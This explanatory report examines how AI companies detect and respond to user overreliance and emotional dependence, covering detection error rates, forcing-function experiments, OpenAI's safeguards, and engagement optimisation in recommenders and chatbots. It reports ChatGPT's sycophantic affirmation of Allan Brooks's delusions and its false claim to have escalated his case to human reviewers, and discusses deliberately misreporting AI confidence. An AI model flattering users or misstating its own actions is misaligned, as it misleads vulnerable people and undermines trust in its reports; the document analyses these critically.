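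At the severe end of the reliance scale, users consulted Claude compulsively over 40 to 300 exchanges and asked questions such as "should I shower or eat first". Some conversations contained evidence of actual harm. Users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

This study also shows why satisfaction is a poor test of whether a conversation was good for someone. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's words or judgments, but users who had adopted false beliefs still tended to rate their conversations favorably. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who leaves ratings could explain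 the increase.

OpenAI's estimate, published in October 2025, counts people instead of conversations. It cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's rates, because one very attached user may account for dozens of conversations in a week. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users at about that time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI cautioned that the estimate could change materially as its definitions and methods improved.

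### Why most flags can be wrong

OpenAI compares detecting emotional dependence to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have heightened attachment, or 1,500 people in a million. Suppose a detector finds 90% of them (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Both of these rates are assumptions, since OpenAI did not publish error rates with its estimate.

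| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened attachment | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| No heightened attachment | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags, or about 12%, are correct. The detector wrongly flags just 1% of unattached users, but there are so many unattached users that these errors make up most of the flags.

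Finding more of the attached users would barely help, because even with perfect sensitivity only 13% of flags would be correct. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would make 57% of flags correct. Even without either improvement, the detector would do much better where attachment is more common. If one user in ten on a companion app were heavily attached, about 91% of flags would be correct.

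Waiting for a second flag would also improve the result. If the detector's errors were independent from week to week, 92% of the users it flagged twice would really be attached. In practice, the errors would often repeat, because someone who writes romantic fiction with ChatGPT or is just effusive could set off the same false alarm every week. Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on recurring and combined patterns instead of isolated signals, which is sensible but cannot remove these repeated errors.

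Their own tests show how much a detector's reliability depends on how common real cases are. In the test sets, one message in five was a real case, a far higher share than in the conversations themselves. The best detector for emotional dependence found 78% of the cases, and 79% of its flags were correct. In the full collection, only 178 of the 12,726 user messages showed emotional dependence, so if false alarms were equally common on all other messages, about 18% of the detector's flags would be correct. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because half of the other messages in the test were deliberately difficult ones that showed another behaviour on the list. If all the false alarms came from those, about 56% of the flags would be correct.

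These errors also distort estimates of how common attachment is. In the example, a company that simply counted flags would conclude that 1.1% of its users were attached, more than seven times the true figure of 0.15%. For the count to match the true figure, the detector could falsely flag no more than about 0.15% of unattached users, so a small change in accuracy could greatly change the estimate.

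If only 12% of flags are right, a company has little basis for doing more than suggesting a break. Failing to flag a dependent user can also be harmful. Nguyen and colleagues describe a lawsuit in which the mother of a 14-year-old alleges that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from offline activities before he died by suicide.

The same flags would still be valuable for marketing, because attached users would be about 80 times as common among flagged users as among users in general.

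### Dependence, attachment or addiction

Even an error-free detector would not establish whether the people it identified had a problem. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* traces the questionnaires in this field to research on internet gaming and smartphones, which borrowed from the criteria for substance disorders. Those criteria include preoccupation, loss of control, distress when the activity is unavailable and a need for more of it for the same satisfaction. Critics cited in the paper object to treating heavy ChatGPT use as a disorder without clear evidence of impaired control, distress and damage to the rest of a person's life.

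Conversation logs contain little of that evidence. The single report of compulsive return in the companion-app conversations might mean that compulsion is rare, or that people seldom admit it to the chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that records of use over time and users' own reports would capture compulsion better.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* surveyed 114 adults in August 2024 about their motives for using AI, and again in August 2025 about problematic use. Few had serious difficulties. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and seven people scored above the midpoint. Stronger motives of every kind, including purely practical ones, predicted higher scores a year later. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties had a correlation of 0.69 with problematic use, compared with 0.44 for frequency of use. The researchers suggest that a drift towards emotional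 use could be an early warning, which a company could see in its logs.

The case for that warning sign is weaker than the correlation suggests. Participants reported emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so either could have come first. The two measures also overlap, because the problematic-use questionnaire covers turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety. The researchers dropped two of its original items, on irritability without access and failed attempts to cut down, because a separate measure of dependence covered similar things. Those items come closest to what most people mean by addiction, so a high score on the shortened questionnaire is weaker evidence of addiction than a high score on the full one.

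Attachment can also grow without dependence. The 114 adults had all taken part in a five-week experiment in 2024, in which 89 people used an AI system daily for social and emotional conversations and 60 carried on as usual. The first group reported feeling more attached to the AI and seeing it as more empathetic, but showed no measurable increase in dependence. A year later, the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups. Five weeks of assigned conversations may not closely resemble a relationship that someone seeks out, but the result is evidence against the idea that emotional use generally leads to dependence.

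Some users benefit. Experiments reviewed in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* found that talking to an AI companion can temporarily reduce loneliness, especially when people feel heard, and Nguyen and colleagues cite users who credit a companion with easing suicidal thoughts. Other research in the same reviews links intensive companionship use to lower well-being and describes lonely users who grew more disconnected from the people around them. These findings are compatible, since a companion could relieve loneliness in the short term and still worsen it over a year.

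One woman in the companion-app conversations often talked to a chatbot called Lexa about her family and her relationship. She thanked it for making her feel better, and Nguyen and colleagues quote this message as an example of dependency, one of the harms they list. Lexa had also encouraged her to look for human support, and she had replied that she could not afford a therapist. Her message could equally be evidence that the chatbot was helping her when little else was available.

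## Using the estimate to protect users

An assistant that adapts to its user needs a rule for choosing among several ways to help. Before each reply, it applies the rule to its estimate of the user's reliance and other information, such as how likely its answer is to be wrong.

Suppose the office worker asks whether a contract lets her client cancel. If the system estimates that she is unlikely to check its answer, it could ask for her own reading of the clause before showing the answer, or show the answer and ask her to justify accepting it. It could also show how uncertain it is, give a reason to doubt the answer, or make her wait ten seconds before she can copy the text. If the estimate concerns her late-night talks, the system could suggest a break or encourage her to call a friend.

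Cognitive forcing functions are measures that make people stop and think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgments. It describes earlier research in which people who had to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong overrelied on the AI less than people who saw ordinary explanations. But people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. This is the main argument for a system that adapts, using these measures only for the people who need them and only when they need them.

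### Fitting help to people who overrely

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (2025). Participants spent 20 minutes playing a doctor who treats sick aliens. Treating each alien meant solving a logic puzzle, and an AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

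The researchers first needed to know who overrelied on the AI. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that a person's overreliance rate stayed stable through a session, but personality questionnaires barely predicted it. Swaroop and colleagues instead used probe questions, puzzles with a deliberately wrong recommendation, like the planted errors in a reliance drill. In an experiment with 147 people, two probes were enough to sort participants into a more and a less overreliant half with 92% accuracy. Adding response times or personality scores made no difference. Easy puzzles worked better as probes than hard ones, probably because almost everyone relies on the AI when a puzzle is hard.

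The researchers defined the two halves by behaviour in the same ten minutes that contained the two probe questions. The 92% therefore shows how well the questions summarise a short session, but not whether they predict what someone will do next month.

The personalised rule hid the AI's advice from overreliers whenever the AI was uncertain. The other participants mostly saw the advice before answering, because they could check it and even a wrong suggestion might save them some work. On easy puzzles where the AI was certain, they had to answer before seeing it. In the main experiment, 526 people spent about six minutes answering two probes and then received one of four kinds of help. The table gives their accuracy minus the AI's, in percentage points, with half marks for a second-best medicine.

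| Help after the probes | Overreliers | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for the person's own group | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| Rule for the other group | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| Advice before every answer | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Random mix, sometimes with no advice | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Personalising clearly helped the overreliers, who did six points better than with the usual design, which shows advice every time. But it brought no significant improvement across all participants.

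The table also suggests that one rule for everyone might have worked as well. The personalised rule hid the AI's advice from overreliers when the AI was uncertain. Participants who did not overrely had advice hidden in the same way if they got the "wrong" rule. If everyone had been given that rule, the scores of +3 and +8 would average about +6, compared with +4 for personalising. Participants who did not overrely also took 40 seconds per puzzle under it, instead of 51. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, and Swaroop and colleagues did not test one rule for everyone, but their results give no reason to think that personalising was better.

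Personalising may even have made the careful participants less careful. They accepted wrong advice 41% of the time with the rule designed for them, compared with 18% with the random mix. The researchers' explanation is that six minutes of varied help was too short for them to learn to check the AI. If so, choosing help based on an estimate of a user's reliance can change that reliance and make the estimate out of date.

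### Learning when to help

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used an algorithm to find the rule. Participants chose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person, such as someone who wants to become more flexible. The system could offer no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

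The researchers first gave 142 people a random mixture of these options. They then used reinforcement learning, which finds the actions that earn the most reward, to choose an option for each of 64 situations. A situation combined the topic, the person's earlier answers, whether the AI was right, and the person's need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy hard thinking. The reward was

reward = (1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × accuracy later without help

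where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that the designers set. At 0 the algorithm cares only about getting the current answer right, and at 1 only about what the person learns.

They tested the resulting rules on 316 new people and then on another 964. In both experiments, the rule for immediate accuracy significantly beat always showing a recommendation with an explanation. In the larger one, it also beat both showing only explanations and choosing help at random. Some participants outperformed the AI, which people working with an AI often fail to do. In the first experiment, those with a high need for cognition scored 75% with this rule, against 71% for the AI alone and 59% for people alone. In the second, those with a low need for cognition scored 77%, against the AI's 73%.

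The researchers gave the algorithm information that no real assistant has, which was whether the AI was wrong. They used this as a stand-in for the AI's uncertainty and acknowledge that it is unrealistic. The learned rule mostly showed advice when the AI was right and withheld it when the AI was wrong. For people with a low need for cognition, it sometimes offered the button instead of withholding advice, but they pressed it only 21% of the time (compared with 52% for the others), so the effect was similar. The accuracy rules for the two personality groups did not differ significantly.

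Most of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the AI's errors rather than about the user. The experiments are stronger evidence for withholding advice that is likely to be wrong, whoever is asking, than for adjusting AI to individual users. Harvard SEAS, the engineering school where the researchers did this work, presents it as support for that kind of adjustment.

Teaching people was harder than improving their answers. In the first experiment, participants with a low need for cognition learned more under the learning rule than under the accuracy rule. The second experiment did not replicate this difference, but in it these participants learned more with explanations alone than with explanations and recommendations. They also overrelied more with explanations alone, so a company that judged its safeguards only by overreliance would drop the design that taught these participants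 more.

### Adapting to the moment

Srinivasan and Thomason compared adaptive and constant versions of the same safeguard in *Adjust for Trust* (2025). Laypeople answered science questions (30 people per condition), and doctors diagnosed fictional patients (20 per condition). After each of 30 questions, participants saw the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

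In one experiment, the system gave a reason why its answer might be wrong whenever trust rose above 8. At those moments, overreliance was 10–23% lower than without the safeguard, and accuracy was 8–20% higher. Giving a reason every time helped less, and when the AI was overconfident, doing so left highly trusting people worse off than having no safeguard. A ten-second pause at moments of high trust also helped.

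This is the best evidence that a safeguard works better when people see it less often, perhaps because they stop reading a warning that is always there. But the groups were small, and Srinivasan and Thomason tested for statistical significance only against no safeguard, not against a constant one.

The researchers also learned how much people trusted the AI by asking them after every question, which would be tiresome in a commercial product. When they tried to infer trust from the course of the interaction, their best method had a correlation of 0.51 with the reported ratings. No method scored above 0.5 on F1, which combines precision and recall, at detecting either high or low trust.

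*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents another adaptive system, which learns what kind of support suits each decision-maker without asking about trust. Srinivasan and Thomason object that the system assumes people will keep responding to a given kind of help in the same way. Their objection seems right, because the careful participants in the alien experiment checked less after their help changed.

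None of these experiments shows that a rule fitted to the person beats a well-chosen rule for everyone. For task reliance, a company could reasonably start with the product instead of profiling its customers. Microsoft's *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues, 2025) gives product teams questions about what overreliance would look like in a particular feature. It then sets three design goals, with strategies, examples and questions for testing the design on users. Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues derived these goals from barriers to appropriate reliance that they had observed in several studies (*Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, 2025). An email assistant designed this way might ask every user to confirm the amount before sending a payment request. The office worker would get the reminder she needs without the company keeping a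 score of her dependence.

### Breaks and encouragement to see other people

OpenAI's safeguards against emotional reliance are the best documented. The company announced its break reminders in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). The reminder is a pop-up that reads "is this a good time for a break?" and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which is labelled as a way to stop.

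OpenAI says its break reminders appear during long sessions, but session length is a poor measure of dependence. Someone who spends an afternoon on a spreadsheet could see a reminder, while someone who sends a few desperate messages every night might not. The announcement includes no data on whether people took breaks. To find out whether reminders help, OpenAI would need to show them to a random group of users and compare that group's use and well-being with everyone else's weeks later.

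Another simple intervention is to give people in distress the number of a crisis line. Stanford researchers who studied delusional spirals, in which a chatbot reinforces a user's false beliefs, found that many participants had repeatedly reached a crisis while messaging a chatbot, and suggest that phone numbers may not be an effective response. People whom a phone number had helped early on might be less likely to end up in such a study, so this is only weak evidence about the average user.

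In October 2025 OpenAI went further by changing how the model replies. It wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, checked them with clinicians and trained the model to follow them. In OpenAI's example, a user prefers talking to AI rather than to people. The model replies that it is there to add to what other people give, "not replace them". But it ends by asking why talking to it feels easier, which invites another message.

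OpenAI reports three results for emotional reliance:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Recent ChatGPT conversations | About 80% fewer replies that fell short of the guides |
| Experts' ratings of difficult conversations | 42% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, an older model |
| Automated test on difficult conversations | 97% of replies acceptable, up from 50% |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the automated scores more precisely, as 0.507 for the August version of the model and 0.976 for the October one. Part of this jump comes from the test itself, which OpenAI built around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the earlier score was bound to be low. The experts' ratings show a smaller improvement. Across all the mental health topics they reviewed, experts agreed only 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

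All three results describe the model's replies, so they do not show whether users became less dependent, saw more of their friends or found the new replies irritating. OpenAI has added emotional reliance to the standard tests for its future models, which should make it easier to notice if a later version does worse.

### The Brooks transcripts

A detector does little to protect users if nobody acts on it, as the case of Allan Brooks shows. In May 2025, over nearly a month, ChatGPT convinced Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him and that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet. With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, whom Fortune (2025) identifies as a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words.

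Adler applied safety classifiers that OpenAI had developed in its research with MIT. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. The classifiers label the chatbot's behaviour, so they measure sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree at the user's expense) more directly than dependence. The rates would be less alarming if the same classifiers flagged ordinary conversations about as often.

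Adler ran the classifiers after the conversation was over. It is unclear whether OpenAI was running them at the time, and Futurism notes that the company has not said it uses them. The case shows that OpenAI had tools that could have detected the pattern, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI saw warnings and ignored them. To protect Brooks, someone would have had to run the classifiers on his conversations and decide how to respond to a flag, such as with a different reply, a pause or a human review.

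According to *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), Brooks eventually asked for help by telling ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened. ChatGPT claimed that it had escalated the conversation, and later that human reviewers would see it as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot escalate conversations or see whether automatic systems have flagged them. This kind of false reassurance is dangerous because a user who believes help is coming may stop looking for it.

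Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. When he objected, he received general advice about the model's errors. Adler recommends giving chatbots an accurate list of their own features, regularly testing whether they describe themselves honestly, and staffing support teams to recognise serious reports, none of which requires a better estimate of dependence.

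### When safeguards do harm

A safeguard against overreliance can push people into rejecting good advice, which is a danger for anyone who already distrusts the system. In the diagnosis experiment, doctors with low trust rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, and more warnings would have done little to help them. Srinivasan and Thomason instead gave participants with low trust an explanation supporting the AI's answer, which reduced underreliance by 13–31%. When they tried both safeguards with a real language model answering science questions, overreliance fell from 56% to 42% when trust was high, and underreliance from 65% to 44% when trust was low.

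Protecting users therefore sometimes requires increasing their reliance on the system. But a company that can increase reliance could also persuade a hesitant customer to accept a wrong answer or keep a subscription, and knowing who is hesitating makes this easier.

Safeguards can also annoy people until they stop paying attention. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research on "alert fatigue" among physicians and notes that, in some studies, cognitive forcing made people more inclined to defer to the machine. Users of a consumer chatbot can leave for a product with fewer interruptions. However, Buçinca and colleagues found no trade-off between how much people learned and how much they enjoyed the task. OpenAI tested safety summaries, a feature meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that build up over time, and found that users had no meaningful preference in everyday chats between replies with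 and without them. Companies under commercial pressure are probably more likely to keep a safeguard that ordinary users rarely notice than a ten-second wait.

Emotional safeguards carry a different risk, because a lonely user may feel rejected when a chatbot encourages them to see other people. The woman who confided in the companion Lexa had already been urged to find human support and could not afford a therapist. A colder chatbot would have given her less help, with nothing to replace it. False alarms make this worse. If only about 12% of flags are correct, as in the earlier example, most people who get a protective reply do not need one, which favours replies that do little harm to people flagged by mistake. Mentioning friends in a warm reply is a small imposition, but ending the conversation or becoming distant could hurt someone who was only having a bad evening.

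### Misleading people for their own good

A system that can predict how users respond to advice might help them most by misleading them. Vodrahalli and colleagues found in 2022 that misreporting an AI's confidence could improve the decisions people made with its help.

Suppose, for example, that the office worker gets 70 out of 100 invoices right by herself and ignores the AI's verdict whenever its stated confidence is below 90%. The AI is right 80% of the time and accurately reports 80% confidence, so she ignores it. If the display falsely showed 90%, she would follow the AI and get 80 right instead of 70.

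It would also keep her from noticing when the AI gets worse. If the AI were right about only 60 of the next 100 invoices and the display still showed 90%, she would do worse than working alone. The company could correct the display, but it might choose not to because a product that shows high confidence is easier to sell.

Some of the protective experiments also relied on deception. Probe questions present advice that the researchers know is wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason showed participants with low trust a ten-second message claiming that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. The message didn't reduce inappropriate reliance or improve decisions.

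Withholding advice is easier to defend than showing a false confidence figure, because users can see that advice is missing and ask why, but they can't tell a false figure from a true one. Srinivasan and Thomason reject using models of trust to misrepresent what an AI believes, and they encourage designers to tell users that the assistant is modelling their trust. A pause or a reason for doubt can still work when users know why they are seeing it. Most well-meant exaggeration would fail under such openness, because an office worker who knew that the company had inflated the number for her benefit would start discounting it again.

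## Optimising for return visits, from recommender systems to chatbots

Long before chatbots, companies were predicting return visits and trying to increase them with recommender systems, the software that chooses which video or post a person sees next. A recommender, such as the one behind X's feed, scores each candidate by predicting how the person will react to it, then shows whatever scores highest. Its effect on users therefore depends heavily on which reactions the company counts as success, and the large platforms have changed their criteria several times.

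### From clicks to watch time

In early 2011, according to Business Insider, YouTube's engineers were using machine-learning software to maximise clicks. Views rose sharply, but people often hopped from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones, partly because the recommendations were a poor fit.

The following year YouTube switched to optimising for viewing time. In a post explaining the change, it admitted that its old features had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, even if viewers then abandoned them. The new ones favoured videos that increased the total time a viewer would spend on the site, including on later videos. A short video could therefore rank above a long one if it led to a longer session. Viewing time rose immediately, and YouTube later applied the same principle to its search results.

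The post argued that this was good for viewers because if they watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier". Most of this section is about whether that inference from behaviour to benefit holds. YouTube also had other reasons to want more viewing. The same post compared YouTube's audience with the several hours a day households spend watching television, and mentioned more revenue for its partners.

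According to Fortune (2019), YouTube changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2019 it had two more metrics, total time on the site and "quality watch time".

Facebook made a similar change in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. The feed gave more weight to comments and reshares, and people responded by producing posts that attracted them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from internal documents, that Facebook's staff had warned that the change rewarded outrage, since angry posts attract a lot of comments.

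New metrics have generally joined the old ones instead of replacing them. *KuaiFormer* (2024), a paper from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, still calls watch time its most critical metric. The paper's new method for finding candidate videos raised watch time by 0.13% to 0.41% in three parts of the app. Kuaishou has 400 million users a day and treats a gain of 0.1% as worth having.

### Training a system to shorten the wait

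Retention, the share of users who come back after a given time, is harder to optimise than clicks or minutes because it is harder to trace to a particular video. A click follows one video within seconds, but a person who opens an app on Tuesday evening may be responding to everything she saw on Monday, or to something unrelated to the app, such as the weather. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) explains how Kuaishou dealt with this problem.

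Kuaishou already had eight models predicting what a user would do with each video, such as watch it for a long time, like it, comment on it or skip it early. The app multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and shows the six videos with the highest scores. Cai and colleagues kept these predictions and trained a system to choose the weights, each between 0 and 4, every time a user asks for more videos, based on the user's age, gender, location and recent behaviour. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward based mainly on how soon the user reopens the app, to minimise the total time between visits over many visits. Because this signal arrives hours late, the system is also rewarded for watch time and interactions along the way.

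A long wait means different things for different people, so the researchers divide the actual wait by a predicted one. A separate model estimates the chance that the user will be back within some threshold time, and

predicted wait = (1 − chance of returning before the threshold) × threshold

Suppose the threshold is 20 hours. A habitual user with a 75% chance of returning within that time has a predicted wait of 5 hours, and an occasional user with a 25% chance has a predicted wait of 15 hours. If both return after 10 hours, the ratio of actual to predicted wait is 2 for the habitual user and 0.67 for the occasional user. The same 10-hour wait therefore counts as a failure for the habitual user and a success for the occasional user in training. The researchers also train separate systems for highly active and less active users, because the highly active users would otherwise dominate the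 learning.

So a system built only to increase visits ends up containing an estimate of each user's habit, without anyone at Kuaishou having to label it dependence.

In a live test against the company's previous method, people in the new group opened the app 0.45% more often after about 100 days. The number of daily users rose by 0.2%, next-day retention by 0.053% and seven-day retention by 0.063%. The effect on any one person is tiny, about one extra visit a month for someone who opens the app 200 times. With 400 million daily users, though, 0.2% would be 800,000 people. Cai and colleagues say that retention reflects satisfaction, but all four measures count visits, so the test could not show whether the extra visits benefited anyone.

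### Who is about to leave, and who cannot

Subscription businesses usually approach retention by predicting churn, the share of customers who leave. A company records what past customers did in, say, January, labels each by whether they had cancelled by March, and trains a model to predict the label from the behaviour. Typical warning signs are fewer or shorter visits and recent complaints. The model then estimates each current customer's probability of leaving, and the company can offer a discount to those most likely to leave. More careful firms also estimate how much an offer would change that probability, since some customers will leave whatever they are offered and others would have stayed anyway.

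The bottom of the same list is useful too. Suppose the model gives the office worker a 2% chance of cancelling her AI assistant next month and her colleague a 30% chance. The company is considering raising the monthly price from $20 to $25, and expects the increase to triple each customer's chance of leaving.

| | Expected revenue at $20 | Expected revenue at $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Office worker | $19.60 | $23.50 |
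| Colleague | $14.00 | $2.50 |

The company does best by raising her price and keeping the colleague's the same. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning requires only an ordinary churn model.

A churn model predicts whether customers will leave, but doesn't explain why they stay. Those near the bottom of the list may love the product, may have forgotten that they pay for it, or may have tried to give it up and failed. It takes only a little more information to tell them apart. If the office worker has opened the cancellation page four times without cancelling, or has told the assistant that she wishes she could stop, the company has a fair idea why she is still a customer. It could use that knowledge to help her leave, or to decide against offering her a discount because she is likely to stay without one.

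### Why more use can mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a company that wants only to make its users happy can still make a bad product if it learns what they want by watching what they do. The usual explanation for bad products, that a company's interests differ from its customers', therefore doesn't cover every case. The paper compares the company to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

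In their model, a person going through a feed has two decision-makers inside. One is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. The other looks ahead, and the researchers count its preferences as what the person really wants. After each item, the impulsive side continues automatically with probability *p*, which they call moreishness. Only when it is not hooked can the thoughtful side decide whether to stop. The thoughtful side remains interested after each item with probability *q*. While it is interested, an item is worth *v* on average, and every item costs *W*, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. The averages for a visit are

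items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *pW* ÷ (1 − *p*)

In each line, the first term covers the part of the visit that the person wants, and the second covers the part after she has had enough, when she loses *W* on each further item and gains nothing. If the net benefit of a visit would be negative, the thoughtful side doesn't open the app.

With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these results:

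| Change to the feed | *p* | *q* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
| More lasting interest | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.80 | 10 | 0 |

The changes in the second and last rows both doubled the length of a visit, but one doubled the user's benefit and the other wiped it out. A company that records only how long people stay could not tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only the moreishness, the setting that maximises viewing leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero. If the platform raises moreishness slightly further, the user quits altogether, after a period in which every measure of her engagement was rising. This is also a problem for churn models, because in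 this case the heaviest user is the one about to leave.

They also describe a case where moreishness can help people. In this example, more moreish items are also more enjoyable, so a moderate amount of moreishness leaves people better off and only the excess hurts them.

In the model, retention is a better measure of an app's value to the user than watch time. The thoughtful side decides whether to open the app, so a return visit is a sign that the last few were worthwhile on balance. But this assumes that opening the app is a deliberate choice, which is less true of picking up a phone than of going to a party. Kleinberg and colleagues leave out one feature of addiction, in which past use changes how a person feels with and without the product. They also point out that content embedded in other sites reaches people before the thoughtful side can refuse. A notification at ten to eleven does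 much the same. If opening the app has become automatic, optimising for return visits has the same problem as optimising for minutes.

### How much use people would rather avoid

*Digital Addiction*, a 2022 paper by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, estimated how large that problem is through an experiment. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their smartphone use. The researchers randomly offered some of them money to cut down on social media and similar apps for a few weeks. They gave others a tool for setting daily limits on their own future use, without paying them to use it.

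The two treatments tested for habit and for problems with self-control. People who were paid to cut down were still using less after the payments stopped, as we would expect if their use was habitual. A tool that let people limit their own future use reduced it by about 16%, which suggests that they had trouble controlling themselves, since otherwise the tool should have made little difference.

Neither result alone measures how much use people regret. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to the data, including participants' predictions of their own use, and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, and the participants had volunteered for a study that tracked their phones. It also implies that people apparently did want the rest of their use, which was more than two thirds of the total. Anyone optimising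 for visits will find it hard to separate wanted use from unwanted use, because both are mixed together in the same log.

Facebook has measured unwanted use itself. In 2019, its researchers combined a survey of 20,000 users with records of their activity. They estimated that at most about 3% of American users had "problematic use", meaning that they felt a lack of control and that their sleep, work or relationships were seriously affected. These users spent more time on the site, especially at night. The Wall Street Journal later reported on internal surveys in which about one user in eight described compulsive use that affected sleep, work, parenting or relationships. The two figures differ mostly because they rest on different definitions. Under either definition, Facebook could match users' reports of losing control with their activity on the site, which is the data needed to estimate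 dependence.

### The platforms in court

Several American juries have considered whether social media companies are to blame for this kind of use. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) and YouTube had harmed a young woman who says she became addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury determined that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) notes that a verdict in New Mexico came a day before the Los Angeles one.

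The award was small for companies of this size. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a judge refused to overturn it. Both companies appealed in July.

The states' case was much bigger. It went to federal trial in Oakland in August 2026 over claims that Meta had deliberately designed addictive features and hidden the harm from the public. A whistleblower testified that Zuckerberg had ignored calls to put children's safety first, while Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the company's record. About a week into the trial, Meta settled with 47 states for $17 billion, about 8% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

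The agreement's terms matter more for return visits than the money does. Meta agreed to a hard cap on children's daily time on Facebook and Instagram, pauses during use, limits on "like" counts and no push notifications during weekday school hours. These measures target both the triggers that bring people back and what they see once they arrive. The Associated Press reported that the agreement also ties the reforms to similar action by TikTok and YouTube. That makes commercial sense, because if only one platform sends fewer notifications, it may lose users to the others.

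Meta settled with an 18-year-old woman from Mississippi at the end of October, during jury selection in the second Los Angeles test case. Her claims against Snap, the maker of Snapchat, and those of a 16-year-old girl were still going to trial at the start of November, according to MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026).

A settlement leaves the states' allegations unproved, and the Los Angeles verdict is under appeal. The verdict also concerns the design of products for children, so it doesn't decide what a company owes adults when its own data show they are dependent.

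### The version called HH

A recommender can only choose among videos that other people have made, while a chatbot writes each reply for the person reading it. If a company chooses between versions of a chatbot by how many people return, it can end up keeping anything in the chatbot's manner that brings them back, including things nobody asked for.

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month, according to The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Nick Turley, who joined in 2022 to develop products and now runs ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial among colleagues used to judging their work by whether the technology was impressive. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important yardstick.

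That month engineers were preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model. They made many versions and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Then they ran an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares what they do. Users preferred the replies of a version known inside the company as HH and were more likely to come back to it every day.

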